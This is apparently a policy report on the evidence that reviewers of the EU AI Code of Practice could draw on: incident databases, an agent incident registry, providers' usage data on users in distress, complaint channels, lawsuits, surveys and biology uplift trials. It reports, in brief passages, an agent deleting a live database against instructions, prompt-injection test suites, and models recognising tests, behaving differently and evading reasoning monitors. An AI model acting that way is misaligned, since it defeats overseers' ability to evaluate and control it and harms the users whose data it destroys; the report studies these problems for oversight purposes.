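Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports to be overrepresented in the AIID. Harm inside private organisations is harder for editors to find. RiskNet adds a lot of material but does little to improve coverage of Europe. About two-thirds of its event reports come from a licensed collection of negative news in Chinese, and most of the others are in English. A failure at a Portuguese hospital that only the local press covered could easily be missing from both databases.

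Many records don't identify a model, which is the most serious gap for the Code. AIID editors aren't allowed to guess the developer from a system's style or popularity. The pooled data of Allmendinger and colleagues include 3,828 incidents involving malicious actors or misuse. For 1,706 of these, the sources named no organisation that had provided or deployed the AI. A victim of voice-cloning fraud, for example, usually can't tell which software the fraudster used.

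An incident report that names a product may still not identify the model behind it, and the Code applies to models. A chatbot can keep its name for years while the company replaces the model behind it. News reports may also not mention that a product runs on another company's model. Allmendinger and colleagues could add only 53 incidents to the 1,901 in their main analysis when they counted suppliers of components such as general-purpose models. The study left out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the true number of such cases could be much larger.

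Delays distort recent trends. Among incidents with a known date for the start of the harm, the date in a database was typically 117 days later, and for a quarter of them it was at least 485 days later. A review in July 2027 would therefore miss many incidents from that spring.

Databases also change how they categorise incidents. The OECD introduced its present method for AIM in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match. The share of incidents that the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* places in the AI Act's "high risk" category fell from 35% in an earlier version to 26% in the current one. New incidents may have been less serious, or the classifying model may have labelled them differently. The Act's risk levels describe uses of AI systems and don't show whether a model poses systemic risk.

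Language models assign many of the labels, and the published checks of these labels vary greatly. Some researchers use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels and corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Collection | Who assigns the labels | Published check |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AIM | Language models | No agreement figure in the OECD's methodology |
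| MIT tracker | A language model | Pilot comparison with expert consensus on 10 incidents |
| RiskNet | A language model trained on labelled incidents | Correct AI Act risk level in 54% of test cases |
| Pooled data of Allmendinger and colleagues | A language model | Kappa of 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents |
| Agent Incident Registry | A human curator | A second person reviewed every label, but could see the first person's choice |

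The MIT AI Risk Repository says its model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. Its pilot, described in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), covered 10 incidents, too few to show how the model handles rare types of harm. The AI Act labels call for particular caution because RiskNet's model was wrong almost half the time when choosing among four levels. Identifying who was responsible can also be difficult. In the pooled data, two language models agreed less on which organisation had deployed a system (kappa 0.66 to 0.84) than on the type of risk (kappa about 0.9).

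### Failures involving AI agents

General databases often omit what tools and permissions an AI agent had, though these details matter for risks such as loss of control. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to record them. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the AIID, for events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. After merging duplicates, they reduced 602 candidates to 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

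They separated cases in which someone suffered real consequences from those in which researchers only showed that harm was possible:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw that a researcher or vendor disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

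Overall, 38% of the records involved real harm, but this share depends heavily on who publishes. If a security researcher posted 50 new demonstrations, the share would fall and agents would appear less harmful. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involved real harm. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raised that figure to 40%.

Kumar and colleagues therefore rule out using the registry to estimate how common failures are, rank vendors, calculate how often attacks succeed or judge whether a safeguard works. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how the agent's safeguards performed. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people see these risks.

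The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Such tests would not catch failures that involve no attacker, like the one in July 2025 on Replit, a coding platform, where an agent reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. If signatories' own tests have the same gap, reviewers could consider adding tests without an attacker to Appendix 3 of the Code, which covers model evaluations.

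### Harms missing from companies' own disclosures

Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to find out which kinds of AI harm companies acknowledge. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and labeled the risks in both the filings and the incidents by MIT subdomain. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the incident.

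In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The result for harms to society depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad domains instead of 24 subdomains, the share of these harms that companies never disclosed fell from 98% to 58%. With the broad domains, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would also count as a warning about damage to public information. Even then, companies disclosed harms to society less often than system failures.

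Companies' disclosure of AI risks has improved considerably. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company had never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies seem to have responded more to the general attention that followed ChatGPT's release than to their own incidents. Of the 972 times a company began disclosing a new type of risk, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company.

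Securities filings are written for investors, so they may omit a harm that a company takes seriously elsewhere. It would be more relevant for the AI Office to compare public incidents with the Frameworks and Model Reports it receives. If several signatories had omitted concentration of power despite well-documented incidents involving their models, the AI Office would have reason to doubt the effectiveness of their search for further risks. A revision of the code could then require signatories to explain why they had set aside such incidents.

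### What reviewers can take from the databases

The databases are useful for finding kinds of harm that the Code doesn't name, but the most common harms aren't necessarily the ones to add. Deepfakes are among the most common harms in the AIID, yet many of the tools that produce them may fall far short of the frontier capabilities that the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. The smaller group of cases in which agents destroy data without any attacker may matter more, because they bear on whether people can still direct a model, which is part of how the Code describes loss of control. Reviewers could use the registry's cases to clarify which of these failures signatories should analyse as loss of control.

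Databases can also help reviewers follow one kind of failure across companies. In the AIID, editors record similar failures in two companies' products as separate incidents and can link them as related. The link shows the AI Office which incidents to examine for a common cause, though it doesn't prove there is one. If agents from three signatories deleted customers' data, the AI Office could ask each company which model was involved, what permissions it had and which safeguards were active.

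Like the incident reports that providers file, the databases lack figures on how much AI systems are used, so counting entries can't show how common a failure is. Kumar and colleagues point out that the overlap between sources also doesn't show how many events nobody disclosed. A ranking of providers would be misleading, because large companies have more products and attract more journalists, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible.

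The same problem arises when reviewers want to know whether a measure worked. Suppose a revised Code required stricter isolation of tests and the number of recorded escapes fell the following year. Companies might have become safer, but they might also have run fewer tests or disclosed fewer escapes, or journalists might have lost interest. To tell which, the AI Office would need companies' records of how many tests they ran and how many escapes they found, including those the press never reported.

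## Usage data, complaints and surveys

Providers hold usage figures that incident databases lack. A company that runs its own chatbot can count its users and conversations and estimate how many show signs of trouble. These estimates describe the scale of a problem better than a list of incidents, but they don't show whether the chatbot caused it. Complaints, court documents and surveys add information that the company may not have or may not want to publish.

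### What signatories must monitor

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release. They use the results to judge whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. They must also use their best efforts to gather information for their forecasts of when a model will reach a higher risk tier. The monitoring covers the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools, access and effects.

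Zacherl's copy of the text gives eleven examples of methods, which signatories must consider but need not use. Several depend on people volunteering information, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and regular talks with affected groups. Signatories can also examine use directly by analysing logs of inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, tracking breaches of their usage rules and the incidents that follow, or reading model reasoning that outsiders can't see.

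A signatory that runs its own product must monitor the model inside that product, so OpenAI has to monitor how its models behave in ChatGPT. The measure does not require this for products that other companies build on the model. If anyone can download a model's parameters and run it privately, the provider may learn almost nothing about how people use it.

Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories are exempt if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Signatories may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and need express permission to train on the test data.

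Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings as a threat. A signatory can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in exceptional cases. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

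Evaluators get access to the model but not to records of how people use it. They can test how a chatbot answers an invented user with delusions, but can't find out how many real users have delusions. Supporting academic research on a model's effects is only one of the eleven optional methods.

### The AI Office's position in July 2026

At the Signatory Taskforce meeting of 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to use real-world usage data in risk assessment. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports the Office's view that information on how people use models and how the models behave can complement pre-release tests. Digital Magazin adds that the data can inform several steps of the assessment.

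The AI Office seems to have explained what usage data can contribute without making any particular analysis compulsory. Digital Magazin treats this as a shift from one-off testing to continuous observation, but the Code has required monitoring after release since July 2025. Neither outlet reports a common metric. Without one, two signatories could both follow the Office's advice and produce figures that can't be compared.

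The answers to the AI Office's August requests for information should reveal more about current practice. If they show that most signatories already analyse usage logs, a revision could turn that method from an example into a requirement without adding much work for them.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It also estimated how much a GPT-5 update had reduced "undesired" responses, meaning those that fell short of its own standards.

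| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses in actual use | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

The two columns on responses use different baselines. For actual use, OpenAI compared the update with the version of GPT-5 released in August, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations. The suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

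Small percentages of ChatGPT's users amount to large numbers of people. Raicu points out in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts those percentages into about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

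These groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would also overcount, since a person who is unwell for three months could appear in a dozen weekly counts. OpenAI gave only worldwide figures, although the AI Act concerns effects on the EU market.

Even so, no incident database could have produced these estimates, because most of the people they cover never appear in a news story or a lawsuit. For a signatory deciding whether harm to mental health is a systemic risk, the estimates are good evidence that the model reaches a very large number of vulnerable people, but much weaker evidence that it harms them.

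### How errors distort rare conditions

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so providers rely on automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring. Fast filters screen messages as they arrive, slower, more thorough classifiers examine what the filters flag, and providers periodically review the logs for problems that both missed. People then have to check the alerts, which becomes harder as the number of alerts grows.

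For its mental health estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each condition and had outside clinicians review its definitions. It then used a detection system to search for those signs in real traffic. The announcement gives no error rates for the system, and because the conditions are so rare, even a low rate of false positives can account for most of the cases detected.

Suppose that 500 of a million users really show signs of psychosis, a share of 0.05%. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

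| | Signs of psychosis | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 998,500 | 998,550 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.145% of users, nearly three times the true share, and more than two-thirds of the people it flags show no signs. If engineers halved the rate of false alarms, the flagged share would fall by about a third without any change in the users. A regulator might mistake that for a safety improvement. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It also warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with these.

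Experts can correct much of the error by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations. In the example, they would find that about 31% were genuine and reduce the estimate accordingly. Missed cases are harder to find because only about one in 20,000 unflagged users shows signs. A random sample of 1,000 of these users would probably contain none.

Experts also disagree with one another. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable agreed in 71–77% of cases. Corrected for chance, that would be a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.42 to 0.54 if they labelled about half of the responses undesirable. OpenAI's prevalence estimates depend on judgements of whether users showed signs of illness, but it published no agreement figure for those judgements.

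### Three channels to the AI Office

People outside the provider can report problems to the AI Office through three channels, each with its own limits.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, but not breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build on another provider's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by that provider | No |
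| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Harmful practices and other violations of the Act | Yes |

The exclusion in the first row, from the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, matters most for the Code. Suppose a man believes ChatGPT made his wife's delusions worse. He can complain that the chatbot, as an AI system, breaks some other rule in the Act, but he can't use the tool to complain that OpenAI failed to assess the risk its model poses to mental health.

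The tool accepts complaints from affected individuals and consumers, according to a guide to the channels from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. But it mainly covers products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A complaint about a small company's companion app running on OpenAI's model would normally go to a national authority.

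The small company could use the second channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but it might not want to risk a dispute with a supplier it depends on. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the company has to give its name, that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the provider can gain access to the file when defending itself.

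Employees have better protection. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they should hear back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, and since 2 August 2026 EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Of the three channels, only this one is likely to produce evidence about internal tests or about warnings that a company ignored.

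All three channels are for reporting violations of the law, and a person can suffer harm without knowing whether anyone broke a rule. The number of complaints will therefore be a poor measure of the amount of harm. Individual complaints can still be useful. For example, the complaints tool requires people to name the country where the incident occurred, which the Commission did not know for the incidents it learned of in 2026. It would help reviewers of the Code if the AI Office also recorded complaints it had to reject because they concerned Articles 53 to 55.

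### Court documents

Lawsuits can reveal records that a company would not publish voluntarily. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and some become public when lawyers file them with the court. The Australian Psychological Society mentions a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. The family's complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

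If that is correct, detection worked but the response failed. Requiring providers to monitor more conversations would then do little to prevent similar deaths, but a rule on what providers must do after a high-confidence alert might help. This kind of failure can't be seen in OpenAI's weekly percentages, which don't cover what happened to individual users after the system flagged them.

A legal complaint presents one side's case, and lawyers choose the passages from documents that support it. Lawsuits also come from a small and unusual group of victims who have a severe injury, surviving records and a lawyer willing to take the case. A settlement can keep the documents secret. Like investigations, court files can explain a failure but can't show how common it is.

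### Surveys of people who suffered harm

Surveys reach people who never complained. Measure 3.1 already lists surveys, interviews and community consultations as methods signatories can use to study how models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

Survey questions about people's experiences with AI are more useful for revising a code than questions about their fears, which many surveys include. Answers about fears may show which risks the public wants regulators to address, but someone can worry about deepfakes without ever having seen one. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, about a third of those who used AI companions reported that a companion had said or done something that made them uncomfortable. Discomfort is a mild harm, and the question doesn't identify the model, but the result has a clear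 denominator and doesn't depend on a provider's data.

A survey for the Code could ask users whether, in the past year, they had lost money, been injured or needed medical care after following a chatbot's advice. It could also ask which product they had used and whether they had told the provider. If 60 of 2,000 users reported such a harm and six of them had told the provider, that would suggest that providers hear about roughly one case in ten, a figure they can't calculate from their own records.

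Ordinary surveys are too small to measure the rarest harms. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a sample of 2,000 users would include only one or two such people. People in a severe crisis are also less likely to take part, and surveys can't reach those who have died. Surveys therefore work best for common, moderate harms, while provider data and health records work better for rare and severe ones.

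### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

OpenAI's figures don't show how many of the users in distress would have been distressed without ChatGPT. Someone with long-standing suicidal thoughts may open ChatGPT at night because nobody else is awake. The conversation would count towards the 0.15% whether it helped, made things worse or changed nothing. OpenAI notes that mental health symptoms exist in every society and that a growing user base will include people who have them.

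The same dispute arises over individual deaths. In its answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility and said the teenager had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Even if that is true, the chatbot may have contributed to his death, since a chatbot can worsen an existing illness. The chat logs show what the chatbot replied, but they can't show what he would have done without it.

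Comparing heavy and light users can also mislead, because heavy users may have been lonelier or more unwell to begin with and may use the chatbot more for that reason. Researchers can reduce this bias by measuring people's mental health before they start and comparing those who began in a similar state. They can remove most of it by randomly assigning what each person uses.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day randomised trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with nearly 1,000 people. The effects of talking to ChatGPT by voice depended partly on people's emotional state at the start and on how long they used it. Very heavy use went together with signs of dependence, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't establish that heavy use caused those signs. Everyone in the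 trial used ChatGPT, so it also couldn't show how they would have fared without a chatbot. It was far too small to detect effects on psychosis or suicide.

Staged releases could provide larger comparisons. Providers often give a new version to some users first, and if they choose those users at random, the two groups should start out equally distressed. Suppose that 0.15% of users on the old version show signs of suicidal planning and the new version raises this share by a tenth. With a million users in each group, the provider would expect 1,500 cases on the old version and 1,650 on the new one. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 56, so the provider could probably detect the extra 150. With 10,000 users in each group, the expected counts would be 15 and 16.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

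The provider has to measure the right outcome, though. OpenAI tested its overly flattering GPT-4o update on a small group of users before releasing it in 2025, and the results looked good because those users liked it. Counting signs of distress can also mislead. A more sympathetic model might lead people to talk about problems they had kept to themselves, which would raise the count even if nobody had become more unwell.

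Health records would avoid that difficulty because they show what happened to people outside the chat. With users' consent, researchers could link the dates of a provider's model changes to later emergency visits or hospital admissions. Using such records with a staged release would be the most convincing design, because it would provide both a fair comparison and an outcome that doesn't depend on the chatbot. It would also be the hardest to run, because serious outcomes are rare and it would therefore need very many volunteers. People who agree to share their medical records may also differ from other users.

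OpenAI reported that undesired responses fell by 65% after the update. This is reasonable evidence that the update changed how the model behaves, although OpenAI both defined "undesired" and measured the change. It isn't evidence that fewer users came to harm, since OpenAI would have to follow what happened to users after the conversation to establish that.

### Privacy and control over the data

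Monitoring conversations for signs of suicide or psychosis means processing extremely sensitive information. Removing names only partly protects people. Sidhu and colleagues raise the concern that attackers may be able to identify people even in pseudonymised or aggregated data. The risk grows as the figures become more detailed. In a country with 100,000 weekly users, a share of 0.07% is 70 people, and dividing them by age group and region could leave groups of one or two.

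Reviewers of the Code rarely need that much detail. A total for the EU, with separate figures for minors and adults, would be enough to show whether a problem is large or growing. Independent researchers could analyse the underlying conversations on the provider's own systems and take away only totals. The EU's Digital Services Act already provides a comparable arrangement for social media by letting approved researchers request data from very large platforms.

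At present, the provider decides what to measure and when to publish it. OpenAI released its estimates in the same announcement as the improvements to its model, without comparable figures for earlier months, so readers can't tell whether the share of users in distress had been rising. Raicu notes that Steven Adler, who had led safety-related research at OpenAI, published an opinion article in the *New York Times* the next day. Adler argued that the public needed more than the company's word that it had dealt with the problem.

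Publishing also puts a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI's figures led to headlines about a million users in distress, while a competitor that published nothing got no such attention. If the Code called for the same figures from every signatory with a large consumer product, candid companies would no longer be at a disadvantage.

The AI Office can request the data without waiting for a revision. It could ask each provider for the share of EU users flagged in a given month, the definitions and error rates behind that share, and any change to the classifier since the previous count. The answers would also show whether the providers' definitions are similar enough for a revised Measure 3.5 to adopt a common one.

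## Experiments and model evaluations

Incident reports and usage data describe harm that has already begun. That is soon enough for most harms, because reviewers can learn from the first few cases and change the Code before there are many more. But the first serious incident involving biological weapons or loss of control may be a catastrophe. If a model helped someone release a contagious pathogen, the disease could spread around the world before anyone discovered that the model was involved. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* pointed out in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened, and that well-informed people therefore still disagreed about how much to worry. Reviewers therefore have to judge these risks from experiments, model tests and forecasts.

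### Precaution and forecasts in the Code

One recital in the safety chapter accepts the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious danger before the science is certain. In Zacherl's copy, the recital applies the principle particularly to systemic risks that can't yet be fully assessed for lack of good data. It therefore says that signatories should extrapolate from current trends in the adoption and development of models when they identify risks. It doesn't specify how strict the safeguards should be, and another recital says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Still, a reviewer could cite the precautionary recital to support adding a duty about a danger with no recorded incidents.

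Measure 1.1 applies the same idea to the forecasts that signatories give in their Frameworks for when their models will reach a higher risk tier. A signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can use surveys and forecasts made with other providers. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. If most signatories expected to have a model by mid-2028 that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, a revision finished in 2027 could specify safeguards for that tier before any model reached it.

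Reviewers can also check old forecasts against what happened. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released to do so. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes this finding from OpenAI's system card, the document on tests and risks that a company publishes with a new model. If OpenAI's Framework contains a forecast for that threshold, the AI Office can check how accurate it was.

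Measure 1.1 doesn't require signatories to make this comparison. Measure 4.1 comes closer, because the safety margin has to account for uncertainties such as the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A revision could have every signatory list its past forecasts beside the dates when it actually reached each tier. If companies had repeatedly reached tiers earlier than they expected, reviewers would have good reason to call for wider margins.

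### A trial in a biology laboratory

Forecasts depend on knowing what models can do now, and written tests may overstate their abilities. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). This result doesn't show whether a beginner using o3 could do the work in a laboratory. The model evaluation methods listed in Measure 3.2 include "human uplift studies", which measure how much more people can do with a model's help than without it.

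*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory study of this kind, a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

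Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

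Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half, so they don't prove that the models didn't help.

Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

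The trial was too small because the work proved harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is about four times as many participants as this trial had, and each would spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

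### Why later models may help more

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the trial was running, and the results were published six months after the last session. One of the trial's authors wrote for METR that in-depth studies often don't fit companies' release schedules. Trial results available to a review held every two years will nearly always be about models that people have stopped using.

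This would matter less if the novices had failed mainly through clumsiness, which a better model can't fix. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials for the DNA assembly task. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested a success rate of 21% at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate may have been as high as 41%.

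Much of the failure therefore happened at a step that people can do on a computer, where the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. A new trial would be needed to settle that, but the reanalysis is a strong reason not to assume the 2025 result holds for current models.

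Comparing different studies of novices also shows a gap between results on computer-based tasks and results in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the laboratory trial with a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both studies used models of roughly the same generation, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. The review adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of complete beginners could therefore miss the users who benefit most.

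Manual skill may also become less of an obstacle. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on people's inexperience for protection. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. However, very few completed the whole sequence.

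Robots could take over some of the laboratory handling. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks, including writing code for liquid-handling robots. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In a laboratory check, a robot running scripts from an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly.

A newer trial provides more reassuring but weaker evidence. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small uplift trial of Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Participants planned biological work but did none in a laboratory, and the company concluded that Beam gave them no material uplift. It is important to test a downloadable model for uplift before release, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. But a small trial can easily miss a real effect, and reviewers can learn little from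 plans about how well participants would carry them out.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. It is better suited to ruling out very large effects for mid-2025 models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's companion survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial's upper estimate for a typical task was well below that, at 2.62. If a repeat with current models came close to five, reviewers could tighten the Code's rules on biological risks without waiting for an attack.

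### Harm to children that model tests can miss

The laboratory trial showed less danger than written tests had suggested. The opposite also happens, when a model does well in tests and people still come to harm. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or credibly might have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor and the rest from the AIAAIC and the AIID, then recorded the failure that led most directly to each incident:

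| Main failure | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, design or governance | 779 | 59% | A chatbot in Snap's app discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, made fake nude images of classmates |
| Model behaviour or technical fault | 196 | 15% | A school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun |
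| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | A system leaked a child's personal information |

The study found that most publicly reported harm to children arose in ways that testing the model alone is poorly suited to catch. This finding is provisional, because two people coding the same incidents agreed only moderately on the type of failure (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), and because press coverage favours sudden events, which affects both the study and the databases it draws on. Despite its title, the study ran no benchmarks on the systems involved, so it can't show how many of them would have passed.

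The 15% also understates how often a better model might have helped, because each incident received only one label. In one case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after talking for months with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues attribute the incident mainly to design that encouraged overreliance or made the chatbot seem misleadingly human, but a model trained to discourage dependence might have behaved differently in the same app. However, the data also include systems that the Code doesn't cover, such as the weapons detector.

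The Character.AI case suggests a way to improve testing. Months of conversation can end in harm even if no single message breaks a rule, so evaluators who score one reply at a time can miss the problem. They could instead simulate a vulnerable teenager over many sessions and judge the whole relationship. One of the Code's recitals already calls on signatories to consider, where foreseeable, the software that others may build a model into. A revised Appendix 3 could call for tests over long conversations if a signatory found that this kind of harm was a systemic risk.

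Tests of a finished product can also mislead reviewers about the underlying model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that some of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its own chatbot gives the model. Another company building a companion app on the same model would write its own system prompt, which might lack that protection. To revise a code that covers models, reviewers need test results both with and without the provider's system prompt.

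### Models that recognise tests

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside a study. Participants in the biology trial had a fully equipped laboratory and work already split into separate tasks, which made the trial easier than a real attempt and might lead reviewers to overestimate the danger. However, they had only eight weeks and little practice with AI. A determined attacker could take longer, so reviewers might also underestimate the danger.

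Another problem with model evaluations is that the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the newer model is better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks such monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, much of its value where it matters most.

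Counting how often a model mentions being tested isn't enough to show how often it recognizes a test. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did so less often than its predecessor, which looked like an improvement. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, however, further analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without writing this down. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic at the time that this wasn't yet distorting the results much, but he expected later models to get better at telling the difference while mentioning it less.

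Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and avoids the action in those. Evaluators will measure a rate of 0.1%. If the next version is just as dangerous in real use but recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.01% and the model will look ten times safer.

A model can also mistake real surroundings for simulated ones, as Claude did in Anthropic's 2026 break-ins, and may then do things it would otherwise avoid.

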